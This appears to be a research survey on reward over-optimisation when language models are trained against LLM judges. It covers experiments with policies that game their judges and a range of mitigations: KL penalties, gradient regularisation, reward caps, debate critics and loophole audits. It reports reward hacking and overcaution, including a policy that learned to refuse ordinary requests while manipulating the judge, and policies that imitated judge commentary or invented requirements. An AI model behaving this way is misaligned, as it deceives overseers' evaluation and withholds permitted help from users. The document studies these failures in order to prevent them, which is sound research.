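Even the best judge did not improve this policy. The judge may not be the cause, because training on the correct answers for 150 steps also produced no clear gain. The drop to 2% or 9% with the weakest judges can't be explained the same way, because the policy trained on correct answers kept its ability. For the larger policy, training on correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), and none of the judges produced a comparable gain.

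The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary-looking solutions with a mistake. One problem required adding 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge scored the solution 0.82.

Wang also tested whether a larger capability gap between judge and policy delays exploitation. The test compared the 0.5B policy trained against the 3B judge with the 1.5B policy trained against the 7B judge. The first pairing had the larger gap, both in parameter ratio and in measured skill, but its policy reached the halfway point on the scale in the last column after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other.

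Across all 12 pairings, the final level of exploitation correlated at −0.69 with the judge's ranking accuracy (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and at −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). The judge's own accuracy therefore seems the better explanation, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two formally. All but one judge were at least as large as their policies, and the smaller one solved problems about as well as the policy it graded, so the study doesn't show what happens when a policy becomes clearly more capable than its judge.

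A judge's size alone is a poor guide to how well it holds up. In the table, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 37%, 67% and 85%. But within each model family, the larger judge held up better.

### When the independent check fails too

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be an even poorer guide in open-ended chat, which has no answer keys. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) used a setup like Gao's, with gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model, as the gold standard. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on gpt-oss-120b's ratings, trained three chat models against those judges, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the chat models' answers to 1,000 separate prompts. The reward was the average of the possible ratings from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each.

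Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge was over-optimised by the end. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With reasoning judges of 4B and 8B, the gold standard's score kept rising to the end. The difference had little to do with how well the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement:

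| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose to nearly the maximum |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose to nearly the maximum |
| 8B, reasoning learned without its examples | 86.0 | Similar over-optimisation |

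The length of the judge's reasoning also affected over-optimisation. Three versions of the 8B judge wrote averages of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before each verdict. Policies trained with the version that wrote the least were the most over-optimised, and those trained with the version that wrote the most scored highest with gpt-oss-120b.

The policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to surround each refusal with text that led the judge to accept it as correct. All 100 examples the researchers inspected followed this strategy. Scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then shot up as the strategy emerged. A developer watching only these scores would have wrongly concluded that long reasoning had solved the problem. The researchers rewrote the grading instructions several times to target the trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

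Learning to reason from gpt-oss-120b's examples may have given the small judges some of its weaknesses, so text that fooled a small judge also fooled the large one. That would explain why the 8B judge trained without those examples did not produce the same result. But shared training cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy's answers also fooled GPT-4.1. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the 8B policy above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder general prompts, the policy scored only 39%.

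The researchers also trained a Llama policy with a judge that compared pairs of responses. The policy scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts, nearly as high as OpenAI's o3, again by writing text aimed at the judge. One way it did this was to add requirements the user had never made. GPT-4.1 then marked the competing answer down for not meeting them.

Zhou found the same transfer between judges on maths, without any text aimed at the judge. Qwen3 4B judged its own answers and was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers, so training used only whether the judge's score passed a threshold. Zhou also limited the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

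The table shows how often other judges, which had played no part in training, accepted the policy's wrong answers:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring three judges to agree did not make the check reliable. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict as the training signal, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A unanimous vote would catch most mistakes if the judges' errors were independent, but all three tended to accept the same plausible-looking wrong answers.

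A simple calculation shows when this gap can become large. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's approval rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$\big[a t + (1-a) f\big] - a = (1-a) f - a(1-t) \le 1 - a.$$

At 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84%, which limits the gap to about 16 points, and the measured gap was 9. The gap can therefore be largest when the model is often wrong.

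When Zhou rewarded the policy for matching the correct answers instead of for the judge's approval, the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point during training, so DPO itself did not cause the gap to grow in the judge-rewarded runs. When Gemma 3 12B served as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation, so a single run without it is weak evidence that a judge is sound.

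### Blind spots that turn into refusals

A policy can pick up a judge's faults without exploiting the judge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO to answer short factual questions or admit that they did not know. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know". The judge's yes-probability was used only to decide whether to accept an answer, so the answer's reward depended only on that verdict.

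At the usual 50% threshold, one judge, Qwen3.5 9B, accepted 70% to 80% of answers, many of them wrong, and the policies never learned to withhold answers. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. This worked as intended on most questions but had a side effect on questions about former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 such states that were not in the training set. After training, it refused to name 98% of those capitals, though it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries.

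A few of the judge's verdicts caused this. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers because it rated them as probably correct but below the 98% threshold. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being correct for the Roman Republic.

To confirm this, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only those 12. When the list accepted about as many answers as an answer key would, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals if all 12 verdicts were positive and 90% if all were negative. With a stricter list, it refused 31% and 97%, and four negative verdicts were enough to reach 85%. Strictness alone can cause some refusals, but the 12 verdicts determined whether Llama kept answering most questions in the category.

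When the software prevented Llama from saying "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused, so training had not erased this knowledge. Depending on the judge used in training, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that the judge itself would have accepted. Training had amplified a mild doubt about the category into frequent refusals.

Mistakes about single answers spread much less to new questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The policy had memorised individual wrong answers, whereas it could recognise questions about former states even when they were new.

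GRPO cancels a bias that shifts every response's margin equally, but the judge's doubt about a topic lowers the margins of answers and not of refusals. Suppose two answers have margins of 3 and a refusal has a margin of 0. If the judge's doubt lowers the answers' margins by 4, they fall to −1 and the refusal becomes the best response in the group. A chat model trained on the margin could therefore stop answering questions on some topics in the same way.

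Combining judges did not solve the problem. Yue and Vance used a majority vote of five judges at the same strictness, and the two policies still refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Judges often reject the same correct answers. In a comparison of four judges from different companies or institutes, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

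The usual measurements did not reveal the loss either. Policies trained with judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally frequent but random rejections. Only a breakdown by question type showed that one category had almost disappeared. The same happened with questions about which country a place is in. Llama policies trained with the strict judges refused 83% of those they had reliably answered before, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

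These results come from short factual questions, and it is unclear how far they apply to open-ended chat. The researchers also tried a task about refusing requests, but they could not test the effect there because the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories.

### Drift that the judge does not penalise

A policy can also fail a check because nothing in the reward keeps its output in the required form. One of the database-query runs in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* ended at 0% accuracy for this reason. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to "yes" on whether a query was correct.

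The accuracy test accepted either a bare query or a single block of code. In the failed run, 1,030 of the 1,034 final answers placed the query inside explanatory prose, which the test rejected. None of the first 400 training responses had this format, but 391 of the last 400 did. The judge gave 270 of those 391 a yes-probability above 50%, even though the test would have rejected them.

The average reward fell from −1.10 over the first 400 responses to −1.41 over the last 400, which does not fit over-optimisation, though the result looks similar. The policy had drifted into the new format without getting a higher reward, and the judge's scores did not reverse the drift. The 0% is also weak evidence about the queries themselves, since some of those inside the prose may have been correct.

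The maths run against GPT-5 Mini also drifted into a rejected format, but it is harder to classify because the judge's approval rose slightly, from 85% to 88%. A developer can tell drift from exploitation by putting the same answers into the required format and testing them again. If accuracy recovers, the policy can still solve the problems but has stopped using the required format.

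## What reduces over-optimisation, and what does it cost?

Several remedies delay over-optimisation or limit its damage, but none makes a judge safe to train against indefinitely. The best results come from two 2026 studies. In one, a small model ended with 67.8% accuracy on maths problems after a change to the update rule, compared with 1.9% without the change. In the other, training a critic alongside the policy kept accuracy near its peak, whereas it fell without the critic. Neither study used the yes-minus-no margin as its reward.

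### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty limits changes that improve the policy's answers in the same way as changes that exploit the judge. In the earlier example of a rare, odd response that the judge overrates, the best policy for the margin writes that response 53% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. Raising $\beta$ to 1.7 brings this below 1%, but it also makes training favour better answers less strongly. If the judge's probability of "yes" is 0.99 for one answer and 0.9 for another, training increases the first answer's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 11 at $\beta = 1$, but only about 4 at $\beta = 1.7$.

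Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with Dr. GRPO. In one set of runs, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a small judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, saw the correct answer and wrote a score from 1 to 5. Both rewards also gave points for following a format. The table shows accuracy on test problems in per cent:

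| Method | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The figures for the smaller policy are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 3.8 points. Those for the larger policy come from single runs.

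Without regularisation, the larger policy lost almost all its ability while training against the judge. The KL penalty prevented this collapse. With the rule-based reward, which was much harder to exploit, the same penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by eight points. The comparison may understate how well a KL penalty can work, because the researchers carried over $\beta = 0.05$ from other experiments without tuning it for maths.

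A variant called reference resets replaces the frozen starting model with the current policy every few hundred steps, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves between resets instead of how far it moves in total. On a summarisation task with a conventional reward model, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but they made no difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Resets work best when they are far apart, which requires many more updates. With resets, the penalty also no longer guarantees that the policy stays close to the original model.

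Early stopping leaves the training unchanged and keeps the checkpoint that scores best on an independent check, so it can only recover the best point a run has already reached. In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained chat models against a reward model and stopped each run according to its win rate, as graded by GPT-4.1 Nano. Early stopping alone raised the 1.5B model's win rate from 20.6% to 21.7%, and adding a KL penalty raised it to 27.6%. For a 3B model, early stopping alone raised the win rate from 26.3% to 44.2%, and adding the penalty raised it to 52.8%. The check was not fully independent, because GPT-4.1 Nano had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model.

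Early stopping requires new labels throughout training. Suppose the true share of good answers falls from 75% to 70% between two checkpoints. With 300 separate labelled answers at each, the fall is 1.4 standard errors, and a developer could easily miss it. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 1,250 labels per checkpoint, although testing both checkpoints on the same prompts reduces the number. A developer who compares many checkpoints also needs fresh prompts for the final measurement, because choosing the checkpoint with the highest score inflates that score.

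### Penalising steep gradients

Gradient regularisation, the most successful method in the table, doesn't tie the policy to any earlier model. It steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the policy's weights would change the score a great deal. With $J(\theta)$ for the average reward of a policy with weights $\theta$, the new objective is

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

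where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument for it starts from an assumption that similar answers have similar quality. If so, a large gap in score between two similar answers must be a mistake by the reward model or judge. Let $P$ be the probability that two answers from the policy are similar but have scores more than $K$ apart, and let $d$ be the largest true difference in quality between answers that similar. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward's excess error in predicting preferences is at least

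$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(d)\big)^2 P,$$

where $K$ is larger than $d$. A policy that produces fewer such pairs lowers this bound. The link from flat regions of the weights to fewer such pairs is less secure, because the proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and text is neither.

The software computes the usual gradient, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and combines the two. In the maths runs, the shift and the penalty both had a strength of 0.001. With those settings, the formula in the published code reduces to the second gradient alone, so the gradient computed at the shifted weights is used to update the original weights.

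Gradient regularisation adds little compute because it needs no new responses or judge calls. On a harder maths set, the policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so each step became about 1% longer. Regularisation might even save compute by letting a developer use a smaller judge. In the GSM8K experiment, a regularised run with the 1.5B judge performed as well as an unregularised run with a stronger 4B judge, and took 84 minutes instead of 88.

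Gradient regularisation also helped in chat. In the early-stopping experiment, it reached win rates of 29.2% for the 1.5B model and 59.2% for the 3B model, beating the KL penalty both times. Its advantage was largest when the reward model was least accurate. For chat, the researchers had to tune $\gamma$ for each model size, much as they had to tune $\beta$.

During the collapse with the small judge, the size of the gradient rose as accuracy fell. A developer could watch for this rise without labels. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that a judge could have broad, flat regions where it is consistently wrong. Gradient regularisation would then lead the policy into them, and a developer watching the gradient would see no warning. All their runs also left out the division by the group's standard deviation. That division magnifies small differences in score, so the gradient may be a less useful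 signal in standard GRPO.

### Capping the reward

A cap replaces the margin $s$ with the smaller of $s$ and some limit $c$, so the policy gains nothing by making the judge more certain beyond that point. A cap of 3 corresponds to a yes-probability of about 0.95. Applied to the earlier group with margins of 6.91, 4.60, 2.20 and 0.41, it gives rewards of 3, 3, 2.20 and 0.41. The table compares the resulting advantages with those of the plain margin, a soft cap explained below, and $\log p$:

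| Yes-probability | Margin | No cap | Cap at 3 | Soft cap at 3 | $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.38 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −0.54 | 0.04 | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | −1.27 | −1.65 | −1.57 | −1.70 |

The cap gives the best two responses the same reward. Training would have discouraged the third response without the cap, but now leaves its probability almost unchanged, and most of the update makes the fourth less likely. The cap loses something useful only if a rise in the judge's probability of "yes" from 99% to 99.9% reflects a better answer rather than just a more persuasive one.

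Capping margins at 3 helps in the earlier group of eight, where a worthless answer had a margin of 14. The cap cuts that answer's advantage from 2.52 to 0.64, the same as that of the four best sound answers. Training still reinforces the worthless answer, but no more than those four.

The soft cap replaces the sharp corner with a smooth curve:

$$r = c + \log \sigma(s - c).$$

With $c = 0$, this is $\log p$. For any other $c$, it is $\log p$ from a judge whose margins are all lower by $c$, plus a constant that GRPO cancels. A developer can therefore treat $\log p$ as a soft cap at even odds, and raise $c$ to preserve more of the reward differences between good answers.

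Any cap removes the margin's protection against a constant lean. If a new wording of the judge's question raised all four margins by 2, three of them would exceed the cap and tie. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences. If seven responses reach the cap and an eighth falls just short at 2.9, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, so a cap works better without the division. When every response reaches the cap, only the KL penalty contributes to the update for that prompt.

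None of the experiments described so far tested such a cap on the margin. The clipping in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* was too wide to act as one, and bounded ratings did not prevent over-optimisation in the experiments with non-reasoning judges. A cap removes the incentive to push the judge to extreme confidence, but an answer that deceives the judge at a margin of 3 still gets the maximum reward.

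### Adding judges or retraining the judge

Adding more judges multiplies the cost of scoring and, as Zhou's experiments showed, helps only where their errors differ.

Another option is to train the judge on the kind of answers the policy writes. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues did this once in *RLLM*, before training the policy. They sampled 16 answers per maths problem from Qwen3 1.7B, the future policy, and had GPT-OSS-120B label them as correct or incorrect. They then trained the judge, Qwen3 32B, on 18,774 of these examples to reason about an answer and write a score. The judge's accuracy on held-out answers rose from 70% to 81%.

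The policy trained against this judge averaged 43.4% on five sets of competition problems, up from 35.2% before training. Training against the untrained 32B judge gave 41.9%, and training against GPT-OSS-120B itself gave 41.3%. Training the judge therefore added only about 1.5 points, and the policy did worse on one of the five sets. Judges trained on other models' answers became more accurate on those answers but did not produce a better policy, which suggests that a judge needs training on the policy's own mistakes.

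Training did not help a 1.7B judge. Its accuracy stayed at about 57%, and the policy trained against it did slightly worse than one trained against the untrained version. The method also needs a lot of compute. Training the 32B judge took 128 H200 GPUs, twice as many as training the policy. Because the judge learned only from the policy's early answers, it could still go out of date as the policy changed. Whitehouse and colleagues did not test repeating the process, which would require new labels each time.

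### Training a critic to argue against the answer

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) tests debate training, in which a critic looks for flaws in each answer before the judge decides. The model being trained, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style maths problems and, under a different prompt, acted as the critic by writing a short objection to each solution. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both the solution and the objection and decided whether the final answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer.

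The software sampled eight verdicts from the judge. The solver's reward was the share in its favour, $r$, and the critic's was $1 - r$. With the margin, the critic's reward would simply be $-s$. For comparison, the researchers trained the solver without a critic, and also against a program that knew the right answers:

| Reward | Peak accuracy on separate problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
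| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Roughly level |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. The lasting accuracy is more useful than the two extra points at the peak, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. Accuracy also lasted across the debate runs. The paper's 99.87% probability overstates the evidence for the higher peak, because the calculation treats several answers to one question as independent. The calculation pools three runs without a critic and four with one.

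Without a critic, the solver learned to add text written to look like the judge's commentary. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not learn to do this, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited it much faster without a critic. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy. Letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further, and accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic. The solver's reply made no difference with the normal judge.

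Several alternatives that use less compute failed to reduce over-optimisation. The solver exploited the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it scored them one at a time. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and worsened the later decline. In preliminary runs, a critic with frozen weights did no better than no critic, so the critic apparently has to learn along with the solver.

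The critic can exploit the judge too. Before the researchers limited its objections to 50–150 words, it used long, forceful arguments to win on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The limit restored the balance but may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. The critic also still used bold type and capitals and objected to trivial ambiguities. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The critic could learn to recognise wrong answers itself, so the difficulty was convincing the judge.

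Debate also makes training slower and more complex. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value for stability, and only about half of each batch went toward training the solver's answers. Debate adds no computation after training, because users receive only the solver's first answer.

In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. Debate prevented this on maths, where a specific error can settle the argument. In everyday chat, it may be harder for the judge to distinguish sound objections from persuasive but unsound ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose testing this with a stronger judge that isn't used in training, but this check can also fail, as the earlier experiments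 with gpt-oss-120b showed.

### When the policy is its own judge

A model can supply its own reward, so the developer doesn't need a second model. In one experiment, Whitehouse and colleagues had Qwen3 1.7B rate pairs of its own chat responses from 0 to 10, and used the ratings to train a policy that started from the same model. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, slightly more than with a conventional 8B reward model. Other language models graded the responses, so part of the gain may reflect preferences they share with the judge.

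The risk is greater if the judge changes along with the policy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied models that used the same weights as policy and judge. In each of three rounds, a model wrote five answers per question, judged them, and trained on its own preferences with DPO. On safety questions, the share of answers that GPT-5, an independent judge, rated good rose from 89.9% to 92.2% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 88.6% to 45.4% for Llama 3.2 3B.

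At the start, the smaller model's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's only 72% of the time, compared with 85% for the larger model's. To test whether this mattered, the researchers reversed some of the larger model's verdicts. With initial agreement lowered to about 81%, training no longer brought a clear improvement. At 72%, the share of good answers fell by 13 percentage points over three rounds.

Most of that damage came from the changing judge. The researchers repeated the run at 72% with a frozen copy of the model as the judge, so that the first update was the same in both runs. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points with the changing judge and by 0.1 with the frozen one. When the model being trained is also the judge, a bad verdict trains it to write worse answers, and the same update makes its next verdicts less reliable.

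Their defence protects the margin itself, here between a positive and a negative verdict, on 16 fixed question-and-answer pairs. The software finds the directions in which a change of weights would alter these 16 margins, and removes half of every update's movement in those directions. Let $M$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the 16 margins, $\Delta$ the planned update, and $Q$ a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $M$. The model makes the update

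$$\hat\Delta = \Delta - \alpha\, Q Q^{\top} \Delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad M\hat\Delta = (1-\alpha)\, M\Delta.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the margins on the 16 examples change by half as much as they otherwise would, to a first approximation. The rest of the update is still applied.

In ordinary training, Llama 3.2 3B's final score was 84.4% with the defence and 45.4% without it, both below its starting score. The defence lowered the final scores of three models that were more stable by 0.2 to 0.3 points. In two stress tests that changed only the selection or wording of the training prompts, it improved results by 2.9 to 34.5 points. It increased training time by 2.4% and GPU memory use by about 4 GB.

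The defence removes changes in the judge whether they are harmful or helpful. In ordinary training of Llama 3.1 8B, about 45% of what it removed would have made the judge more accurate, and 40% would have made it less accurate. In one stress test, 76% of what it removed was harmful.

Freezing the judge is simpler than the defence and worked about as well in that stress test. Llama 3.1 8B finished at 87.7% with a frozen judge, 85.2% with the defence and 74.5% with neither. For Qwen2.5 7B, the defence finished slightly ahead of the frozen judge. These are single DPO runs, where a shared judge changes once per round, whereas GRPO would change it at every update. A GRPO run with a KL penalty already keeps the frozen starting model in memory, so that model can also act as the judge. A frozen judge cannot deteriorate, but the policy can still learn to exploit it.

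### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

A developer can test a judge before training by giving it worthless answers and counting how many it accepts. This count ignores how often the policy would write such answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two in a measure they call exposure. It is the expected number of worthless answers of a given type that earn a reward in each training step:

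$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times f,$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the policy's responses that belong to the type, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a type that makes up 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A type that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first type sooner.

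The researchers tested this with 14 known types of worthless answer. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with GRPO on maths problems against seven judges, using only the judge's bare verdict as the reward and no KL penalty. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how often each measure ranked the first exploited type highest. The last column, based on 24 of the runs, gives the probability that an exploited type scores higher than an unexploited one, where 0.5 is chance:

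| Measure before training | First loophole ranked highest | Exploited type scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's low accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

Predictions based on the judge's ordinary accuracy were worse than chance, because some of the more accurate judges were also easier to exploit. The researchers recorded further predictions before ten more runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first loophole in all six runs with only two planted types, and in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one of the 14 types.

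In the main runs, doubling the exposure also roughly halved the time before exploitation began, and no type with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. All the exploitation in these runs occurred on hard problems. Few answers to those problems earn a reward, so each rewarded answer gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems.

The audit needs only about 4,000 sampled answers, 5% of the number in one training run. But finding a loophole does not solve the problem. In the two runs where a rule blocked the previously dominant type, the policy exploited another type instead, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

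For the margin, a developer could replace the acceptance rate with the average advantage a type of answer would receive, multiplied by how often the policy writes it. A very high margin would only partly make up for an answer type being rare, because no advantage can exceed 2.65 in a group of eight. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar measure for bare verdicts, and it raised the probability in the last column from 0.974 to 0.993. They did not try it with log-probabilities.

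The original model gave these worthless answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first had to include such answers in a round of fine-tuning. The results therefore show which of several available loopholes a policy exploits, but are weaker evidence of how often exploitation arises naturally. The audit also covers only types of answer that someone has already listed, which would not have included the ordinary-looking wrong solutions in Wang's experiments.
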